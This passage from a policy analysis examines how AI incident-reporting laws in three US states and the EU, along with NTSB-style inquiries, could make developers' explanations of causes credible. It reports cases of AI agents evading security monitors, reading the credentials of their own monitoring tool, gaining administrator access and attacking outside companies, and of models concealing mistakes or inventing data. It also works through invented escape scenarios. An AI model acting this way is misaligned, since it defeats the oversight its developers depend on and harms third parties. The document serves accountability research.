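The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also depends on the companies it investigates, since few people understand an aircraft as well as its manufacturer. It invites organizations whose staff or products were involved in an accident to become parties to the investigation. Their engineers join working groups led by NTSB staff and help examine wreckage and check facts. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party. Each party may submit its own view of the cause, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the Board's members vote on the final report. The NTSB can subpoena evidence that a company refuses to hand over.

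| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR's October terms at Anthropic | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Seven agreed questions | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anything relevant to the accident |
| Evidence | Supplied by OpenAI, partly on request | Access close to an employee's | Company cooperation, backed by subpoena |
| Company's control of the text | Could redact any non-public information | No veto, but redactions in set categories | May submit its view, but cannot edit the report |

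The party system has its own conflicts of interest. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield et al., 2000), a RAND study of the NTSB, warned that the companies best placed to help an investigation are often the ones that victims will sue. A manufacturer's engineers may steer a working group toward a cause that would cost the company less, and they learn about the evidence before the victims' families do.

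However, the NTSB can punish a company that abuses its position. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, Boeing discussed the investigation with reporters without permission. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information and said it would subpoena any records it needed. In OpenAI's case, only OpenAI itself could have cut off anyone's access to such information.

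In the Boeing case, the NTSB's legal powers did not get it a record of who had removed the panel at the factory and failed to put its bolts back. Boeing could find no record of the work, and its security cameras had recorded over the footage. A subpoena would likewise not help outsiders obtain training transcripts that a developer had never saved.

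## What AI incident laws require developers to say about causes

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that make developers of the most capable AI models report some incidents to a government agency. None of the three state laws requires the developer to name a cause. The EU expects a root cause analysis, but that requirement is in a code of practice that developers can decline to sign.

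### Three state laws and a possible federal override

Only California's reporting duty was in force by December 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on substantial amendments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

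Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the act also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and it is the first state AI law to require independent audits. The audits start a year later.

Congress could replace all three laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and each state can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass anything similar, according to Capitol News Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes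 that the three states have created "essentially a national framework" without federal action.

The table compares the state laws with two articles of the EU AI Act and with the code of practice.

| | California, New York, Illinois | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | California in force; the others start January 1, 2027 | In force, and enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Originally due August 2, 2026; the Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
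| What triggers a report | Death, injury or catastrophe, or deception by a model that shows increased catastrophic risk | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
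| Must the developer state the cause? | No | Not expressly | It must investigate after reporting | Yes, but not in the first report |
| Must it correct the cause later? | No, but it may | Not expressly | Not expressly | Yes, through updates and a final report |
| Who sees the report | State agencies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities | Same as Article 55 |
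| Who can verify it | No agency gets a new power to check it | The Commission, which can demand information and access to models | National authorities | The Commission, using its powers under the Act |
| Maximum penalty for a false report | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois, if the statement concerns catastrophic risk | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for misleading answers to an authority's request | None of its own |

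### A short and plain statement

Under SB 53, a report contains the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York and Illinois use much the same list.

The developer in the clinic case would probably have to report the incident, because its agent escaped its control and a patient suffered lasting harm. The developer could give the date and say that a loss of control had injured someone and that the agent got out through an open connection during an internal test. That report would satisfy the law without mentioning the training or the researcher's memo.

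If the developer traces the escape to the model's training a week after filing, all three laws let it file an amended report, but none requires one. New York and Illinois are stricter about a separate statement in which large developers must list their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. If that statement contains false information, the state can charge the developer $1,000 a day until the developer corrects it.

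All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements only about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, how the developer manages that risk, or whether it follows its own published safety framework. A false explanation of the clinic escape might fall outside the ban, because the escape injured one patient and a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. An attorney general could argue that a false report is not the "compliant document" the law requires. Failing to send a compliant document carries the same penalty as making a banned false statement.

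The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time, which protects developers who make honest mistakes early on. But because developers don't have to amend their reports, the exemption may also protect a company that later learns the true cause and leaves its old explanation on file.

The penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the earlier example, a $1 million penalty made honesty more profitable only if the chance of exposure was at least 99.7 percent. A $3 million penalty lowers that threshold to 99 percent. A company that repeats a false statement might commit several violations, but changing the calculation much would take hundreds.

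Illinois's auditors won't necessarily check any of this. They must assess whether a developer complies with the section of the law that contains the framework duties and the ban on false statements, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor could find that a company follows its own incident-response procedure without testing whether its explanation of an incident is correct. By contrast, Illinois requires federal substitutes to include independent audits of incident reporting.

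New York's law is the easiest to strengthen because the office that receives the reports may consider requiring further information after a critical safety incident. It could therefore ask for a root cause analysis without new legislation. Under the same law, developers remain free to assert that another person, entity "or factor" may be responsible for alleged harm.

The reports are exempt from public records laws, so customers and other developers won't see them. Each state will publish anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. But none of the laws stops a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy of a report in discovery. A developer that volunteers a damaging cause therefore takes on legal risk and gets little public credit.

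### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

The three states share one definition of a critical safety incident, and it has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
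4. A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

Arnold and Llerena applied this definition to the attack in July 2026 and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. The first three categories require actual harm of a kind that nobody suffered, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met every part of the fourth.

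They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen information to try to pass OpenAI's test, but they might simply have been using every available means to complete the task. In July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

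Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to show. The attack does match two kinds of conduct on the laws' list of dangers, since it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the agents evaded their developer's control. But it caused limited financial damage and no injuries, which is a long way from 50 casualties or $1 billion in lost property. (A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.)

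The evidence published in August makes a stronger case for reporting, because the agents' behavior looks more like subverting the developer's monitoring than anything known in July. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Inside OpenAI, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that monitored them, and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure.

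Whether it shows a "materially increased" risk is still debatable, partly because the laws don't specify a baseline for comparison. OpenAI could compare the models' behavior with that of earlier models or with what it already expected of these models. A company acting in good faith could probably have decided either way. OpenAI may have filed a report anyway, but the public couldn't get a copy from the state.

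### Judging the cause before knowing whether to report

The fourth category's requirement is circular, because a developer has to report an incident if it shows increased catastrophic risk, and whether it does depends largely on the cause. If the Hugging Face attack came from a flaw in one piece of software, OpenAI could patch the flaw and argue that the danger had passed. If training had rewarded models for attacking the systems around them, later models might do the same, and the argument for increased risk would be much stronger.

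So the developer has to decide what it thinks the cause was before it knows whether it must report anything to the government. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting then depends on the information it is supposed to produce.

This gives companies another reason to prefer an explanation that costs them less. Besides lowering their expected damages, it may remove their duty to report. A company that never investigates its training may also never learn the fact that would require it to report. GM's duty to report safety defects had a similar weakness.

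The deadlines make the problem worse. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20. If California's 15-day reporting period started then, a report was due by August 4, the day before OpenAI's staff publicly traced the agents' behavior to training. If the period started only when OpenAI understood that the attack showed increased catastrophic risk, a slower investigation would have given it a later deadline.

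New York and Illinois reduce this problem by starting the 72-hour deadline when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The developer can't delay the deadline by postponing a formal decision, though it can still do so by not looking for the facts.

### Europe's root cause analysis

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures." The article doesn't mention causes, though a regulator could reasonably consider a known cause relevant.

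The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the details. Providers may use the code or another method to show that they comply with Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but Meta has refused.

Signatories agree to investigate the causes of serious incidents and to report a root cause analysis, along with any patterns in near misses that seem connected. The first report can omit the analysis but must describe the chain of events that led "directly or indirectly" to the incident. If a company lacks some of the required information, it must record that. The company updates the report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and files a complete final report within 60 days of resolving it.

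This schedule suits how investigators learn about causes. For a serious cyberattack, the first report is due five days after the company learns that its model was involved, which would have been July 25 for the Hugging Face attack. An update would have been due by August 22, four days before OpenAI published its technical report. A developer could honestly report the network as the cause in July, but it would have to add the training as a cause once it found evidence for that.

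However, the code describes root causes narrowly. The analysis must cover the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, "including the inputs used and any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations." Training is surely a contributing factor, but a cautious lawyer could emphasize the prompt and the missing monitor because the code lists inputs and mitigation failures. A manager's decision to override a warning fits better under the chain of events, and the code doesn't explicitly mention such decisions.

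Which incidents developers must report can also be unclear. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives companies some leeway.

The Commission has published a form for these reports and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. The statement also covers only how the Commission regards a report, so it wouldn't stop an American plaintiff from using one as evidence. The firm expected the form to have a field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, but found no clear one. An official reading a form with no root cause might not know whether the company was still investigating.

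Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. An office agent like the one in the clinic case would probably not count as high-risk. The article has a useful rule that a provider may not alter the system before informing the authorities if the change could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The state laws have no such rule. In draft guidelines on the article, the European Commission (2025) noted that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident."

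The EU's powers are much stronger than the states'. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for breaking the rules or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. For a company with $40 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. A fine that large would make honesty the less expensive choice in the earlier example once the chance of exposure reached 20 percent, but nobody knows yet whether the Commission would impose anything near the maximum.

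### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The first test of these powers involved OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information about their agents' attacks on outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

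Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that the requests dealt with issues such as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used." She didn't mention training or the causes of the attacks, but she was only giving examples. If these were formal requests under the Act, the companies could be fined under it for a misleading reply, though perhaps not for an equally misleading blog post.

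Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, as of December 6, the Commission was "currently assessing" replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month. Faisal (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the decision might slip to January.

The companies may have a strong defense. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers such tests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The duties in Article 55 also apply only once a provider has placed a model on the market, according to The Next Web, which OpenAI says it never did with the main model in the attack.

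There are two answers to this. The first is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the attack, so the Commission could base a case on that model alone. The second is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real companies. The second answer is weaker, because the Act defines such testing as something a provider does outside a laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a sandbox.

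If the exemption does cover these tests, developers will have another reason to attribute an incident to an unreleased model. They also won't have to explain to the EU any failures during internal testing, when they may have switched off safeguards. The American laws don't have this gap because they define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer ever sold it.

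### Laws that reach false explanations without mentioning AI

State attorneys general can investigate or sue a developer even if there has been no critical safety incident. California has sued OpenAI, and Alabama is investigating whether the company violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Alabama has subpoenaed all potentially relevant documents, data and information, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The subpoena covers far more than the four items in an SB 53 report, and it could produce the records behind the June 27 decision, except any that are privileged.

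The fifteen states that ordered OpenAI to preserve its records also called on it to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. States can therefore use general enforcement powers to support whistleblowers as well as to obtain documents. But the process is slow, and a state can spend months arguing about what a company must hand over. California has already complained about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas.

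A developer could face a securities fraud claim if it raised money while blaming an incident on a network error, knowing that the real fault would require retraining its main product, and if that would have mattered to investors. Federal criminal law also punishes knowingly false statements to federal agencies, but under the state AI laws, developers report to state agencies and face only civil penalties.

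These general laws mostly punish misleading statements and don't require a company to explain an incident. State reporting rules don't require developers to give a cause either, so a brief account can be safer than a detailed one. OpenAI's July 21 post called its test environment "highly isolated," which is a specific claim a consumer-protection lawyer can test. A report with only a date and a sentence about the attack would have given that lawyer much less to challenge.

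## Which reporting rules would make causal statements credible

A reporting rule should make a developer's explanation believable by leaving the developer better off telling the truth than lying and by letting outsiders check what it says. The rule also has to work when the developer doesn't know the cause, leave injured people able to sue, and avoid rewarding a company for not investigating. Applying six possible rules to the same invented incident can show how well each meets these standards.

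### An incident with two damaging causes

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased AI agent when it gets onto the internet, enters a payroll company's server and alters the records. Nobody is physically hurt, but 40,000 people get their wages late. The developer learns in stages why the agent did this.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −21 | During training, a monitor flags the model for using a stolen login. A manager closes the alert as a false alarm without reading the transcript |
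| 0 | The agent breaks into the payroll company |
| 2 | Engineers find an open network connection |
| 6 | An engineer finds the closed alert |
| 42 | A review finds that training had rewarded the use of stolen logins |

Blaming the connection alone would cost the developer $100 million in damages, fines and lost business. Admitting the alert as well would raise the cost to $250 million, and admitting the training fault too would raise it to $400 million.

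### Voluntary post-mortems

If the developer can choose what to publish, it will probably blame the connection in the first week. The public may never hear about the alert or the training, because the developer saves $300 million by leaving them out.

OpenAI has tried to make voluntary disclosure more regular. On September 16, 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six incidents, including some in which models had concealed mistakes or invented data. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain that any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overrule them.

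OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and its deadlines are useful. But complex cases involving third parties, which would probably include the payroll break-in, go on a slower track. Legal obligations can also delay the details. The framework covers misbehavior by models, so a report could follow it and still leave out the manager.

OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the six incidents happened because its security controls had been insufficient and its models had advanced faster than it expected. These reasons help explain why nobody stopped the models, but not why the models misbehaved.

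Competition for recruits might help voluntary openness spread anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could encourage companies to publish incident reports, since recruits can see whether they do. It would have less effect on what the reports contain, because a recruit can't tell when one leaves out a manager's mistake.

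### Mandatory narratives and routine data

The state AI laws might not require a report of the payroll break-in, because it injured nobody and fell far below their threshold for a catastrophe. Under a broader law with California's 15-day deadline, the developer could file a truthful report that mentioned the break-in and the open connection but left out the alert, which it would know about by then. The report would still give prosecutors a dated account to compare with later evidence, as Cruise's did.

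Companies can also exploit gaps in a reporting duty. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that when state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

Routine data reports would give the regulator a record of the alert even if the developer never understood its importance. If the break-in happened in early March, a first-quarter report might arrive in late April. If the report listed each alert and how staff had closed it, an official could see that one from three weeks before the break-in was marked a "false alarm" and ask for the transcript.

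### Protected confidential reports

Under a ten-day rule like the one for pilots, the engineer who found the closed alert could report it by day 16 to a body that cannot punish anyone. That body could soon warn other developers that staff had closed an alert without reading the transcript. But it would not name the company, so the 40,000 workers would learn nothing.

Fear of penalties is one reason to keep such a system away from a regulator. Wei and Heim give another, which is that regulators sometimes avoid seeking reports that would make their own record look bad. But investigators find anonymous reports hard to follow up, so they might not be able to check whether the engineer was right.

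Confidentiality suits near misses best because they leave no victims whose claims it could weaken. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm.

### Heavy penalties and whistleblower awards

Suppose the law adds $900 million to what a developer caught lying must pay, and gives a share to insiders who report it. On day 6, hiding the alert would save the developer $150 million. Lying stops saving money on average once the chance of exposure reaches 150/1,050, or about 14 percent, which is plausible when an engineer could earn millions by reporting the alert. The government might hear about it within weeks, but the public might have to wait years for a settlement, as it did with Hyundai.

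Penalties for lying would not make the developer review its training, though. A developer that admits the alert but never starts the review pays $250 million without lying. If the review has a 60 percent chance of finding a fault that adds $150 million to what it pays, starting the review costs an expected $90 million plus the price of the work. The law would therefore need a separate penalty of about $100 million for failing to investigate. The regulator could enforce this fairly easily by asking to see the review, but judging whether the review was thorough would be harder.

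Existing penalties can be much smaller. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the roughly 80 alleged losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be about $200,000, though the state could count violations differently. California also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models, which could cost the company far more.

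### Investigation with compelled access

An independent board with legal powers could demand the alert records in the first week. It could also examine the training if the developer had not. The public might get the basic facts within weeks and the causes within months. Injured people could use the underlying evidence in court even if the law barred the board's opinion, as it does for aviation accidents.

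This is the only design that would reliably work when the developer doesn't know the cause, provided the necessary records still exist. Its main limit is that few people can conduct an inquiry, so most incidents would never get one.

| Design | Is honesty cheaper? | Does it work if the company doesn't know the cause? | Can outsiders verify it? | Can victims still sue? | Does it avoid rewarding ignorance? |
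|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary post-mortems | Rarely, if the cause is damaging | No | Only with the company's help | Yes | No |
| Mandatory narratives | Only with a large penalty for lying | No | Sometimes, against later evidence | Yes | No |
| Routine data | Usually, since the company states no cause | Partly | Yes, by audit | Yes | Partly, but it can reward weak monitoring |
| Confidential reports | For staff more than for companies | Partly | Rarely | Yes, if the facts stay available | Partly |
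| Penalties and awards | Yes, if exposure is likely | No | Sometimes, with an insider's documents | Yes | No, without a duty to investigate |
| Compelled investigation | Yes, in the cases it covers | Yes | Yes, if records survive | Yes, if the facts stay available | Yes |

### Combining the designs

Some of these designs would work badly together. If lawmakers added heavy penalties to a narrative report that doesn't have to state a cause, lawyers would make the narrative shorter. Whistleblower awards could also lead a company to restrict who may read its root cause analysis, which would undo some of the benefit of confidential reporting. Other pairs work better. Investigators can use routine data to decide where to look, and a penalty for lying is more threatening when there is a real prospect of investigation.

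A more promising scheme would spread the developer's duties over time. Within three days of the payroll break-in, the developer would tell the regulator and the payroll company what had happened, which systems the agent had entered and whether the danger was over. It would not state a cause, so it would not have to commit itself to one on day 2 and defend it later. Wei and Heim suggest phased reports of this kind for severe incidents. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice where a fuller report would hinder efforts to contain the damage.

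The weak point of a notice requirement is deciding which events trigger it. Arnold and Llerena would require notice of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They also favor reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose a safety failure. A developer that had seen fifty agents misbehave could argue that it expected the next one to do so. Unauthorized access to somebody else's computer would be a clearer trigger, though it would miss some new kinds of danger. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the definition as it learns more.

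From day 0, the developer would also have to preserve its logs, training records, relevant staff messages and a copy of the model that investigators could run. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to work without the main model and some of the agents' messages. The law would also need a minimum retention period for all large training runs, because a duty that begins on day 0 can't recover an alert record that the company deleted the week before. Companies might respond by writing less down, as Wei and Heim note firms sometimes do when they fear lawsuits. This would affect staff notes more than automatic logs, so investigators might know exactly what the agent did but not why the manager closed the alert.

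By day 60, the developer would file a signed report on the causes, stating its confidence in each. For example, it might be 95 percent confident that the agent escaped through the open connection and 70 percent confident that training contributed. Stating its confidence would let an honest developer mention a suspected cause without presenting it as proven. The report would also describe the alert and list the evidence the developer had not examined. The developer would have to correct the report within 30 days of learning that any of it was wrong.

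However, a regulator can't tell from one case whether the 70 percent was sincere, though it could learn more from several. Suppose a developer reports a 20 percent chance that training caused each of ten incidents, and independent inquiries find that it caused six. If the estimates were honest and the incidents unrelated, six or more would occur less than 1 percent of the time. But few developers will have ten incidents that outsiders have investigated, so reporting a low figure would remain a fairly safe way to play down a cause. The executive who signs may also not know about the alert, which would be less likely if the lead investigator also had to sign and record any disagreement.

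An independent board would investigate severe cases. Officials would first judge severity from the developer's own notice, which gives the developer a reason to understate the harm. The payroll break-in might not count as severe even if the notice were accurate. The board could reduce this problem by also investigating a random sample of milder cases. If investigators find the true cause 80 percent of the time, they would have to examine about 31 percent of mild reports to reach a 25 percent chance of exposure, the level at which a $900 million penalty makes full honesty in the developer's financial interest. A new agency probably couldn't investigate that many cases, so it would also need information from insiders and routine data.

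The law would keep the developer's analysis, such as its opinion that training caused the break-in, out of lawsuits. A jury could still see the facts, including the alert, the transcripts and the number of attempts that training had rewarded. If this protection saves an honest developer $100 million, and a developer caught lying loses the protection, the chance of exposure needed to deter lying falls from 25 percent to about 17 percent (200/1,200).

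Disputes over what counts as analysis could weaken this protection. A state legislature also couldn't make it complete, because federal courts generally apply federal privilege rules to federal claims and foreign courts have their own rules. A developer deciding how frankly to write would have to consider the least protective court that might hear a case. Wei and Heim advise policymakers to settle in advance whether reports are open to discovery, and in the United States that would probably take an act of Congress.

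Finally, severe penalties would apply to statements that the developer knew were false. The company could avoid them if the manager who closed the alert told nobody, because it could then say it had filed the report in good faith. The law could assume that the company knew whatever anyone who drafted or approved the report knew. Companies might then assign the drafting to people who knew little, so the law would also have to require them to question everyone who had handled the alerts.

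### Evaluators inside the companies

The combined scheme starts only after an incident, but an evaluator already working at the developer might notice the closed alert before the break-in. Amodei proposes five elements for AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development. Incident reporting is not one of the five, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow the company's decisions, talk to employees and report incidents. In the payroll case, they could investigate both the training and the manager.

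Developers are already doing some of this voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a program with four outside organizations on November 16, the day California sued the company.

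The OpenAI program covers training, which the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not examine. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish a report on training incentives. Apollo will assess, among other claims, the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run.

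The terms still give OpenAI a lot of control over what the public learns. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which the research nonprofit can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar rule in the payroll case would keep the agent that caused the harm out of the public report. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part, can refuse requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. But Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive the unredacted findings.

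Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. This rule keeps rumors out, and a statement that OpenAI had formally confirmed would be good evidence. But a manager may have explained a closed alert only in conversation, and a company with the same terms could keep that explanation out of the report by declining to confirm it.

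Sam Altman had promised evaluators the same level of access as OpenAI's employees. Transluce says it does not have comparable access, and safety researchers said OpenAI's new safety program fell far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

Evaluators' reliance on developers' money is another problem. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions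 whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. Legislation could partly answer this objection by guaranteeing evaluators access and barring companies from choosing, paying or dismissing them.

### Cost, secrecy and capacity

A full investigation can cost millions of dollars in computing alone. That is small compared with the $300 million at stake in the payroll case, but hard to justify for a minor incident. Duplicate reports add to the burden. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, some of which overlap. A single office could receive AI reports and forward them, as the Coast Guard's National Response Center does for pollution and railroad accidents. Wei and Heim did not calculate whether the benefits of AI incident reporting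 would exceed its costs.

Secrecy is a more serious objection to reporting causes than to reporting other information, because a training fault can't be explained without information about training. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, including information about training, is commercially sensitive. The developer could give the regulator the full account and publish a shorter one that described the behavior and the type of reward that encouraged it, but fewer people could then check the explanation. Arnold and Llerena found outside experts invaluable in analyzing the Hugging Face attack, and many of the useful questions came from academics, online skeptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

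Preserving the evidence would create a security risk. A regulator that kept every developer's unpatched flaws and most dangerous models would be an obvious target for hackers. It would be safer to leave the models in secure storage at the developer, let investigators run them there, and legally ban anyone from altering or deleting them. Reports could also omit the details of a flaw until companies had fixed it. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies, and those companies would need the details before they were made public.

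State agencies often lack the staff to use such reports well, and NHTSA's experience suggests that a federal agency could also fall behind. The number of reports could be very large. Wei and Heim cite a health care estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. At that rate, 50 harmful AI incidents a year would come with up to 15,000 near misses. A regulator could require reports of harm and the most serious near misses, and leave the rest to a confidential system. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead on national security risks, and they criticize state laws that restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI.

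Smaller companies need lighter duties, and often couldn't perform the heavier ones. A startup that sells an office agent built on another company's model doesn't have the training records, so it can't check them for faults. But it may hear about any harm first. Wei and Heim cite a European survey in which 81 percent of consumers with product problems told a retailer or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told the government. The startup could file the notice and keep its own logs, while the model's developer investigated the training. Each company would have a reason to blame the other, as Meta blamed the contractor that ran its test, so the regulator would need both sets of records to decide who was right.
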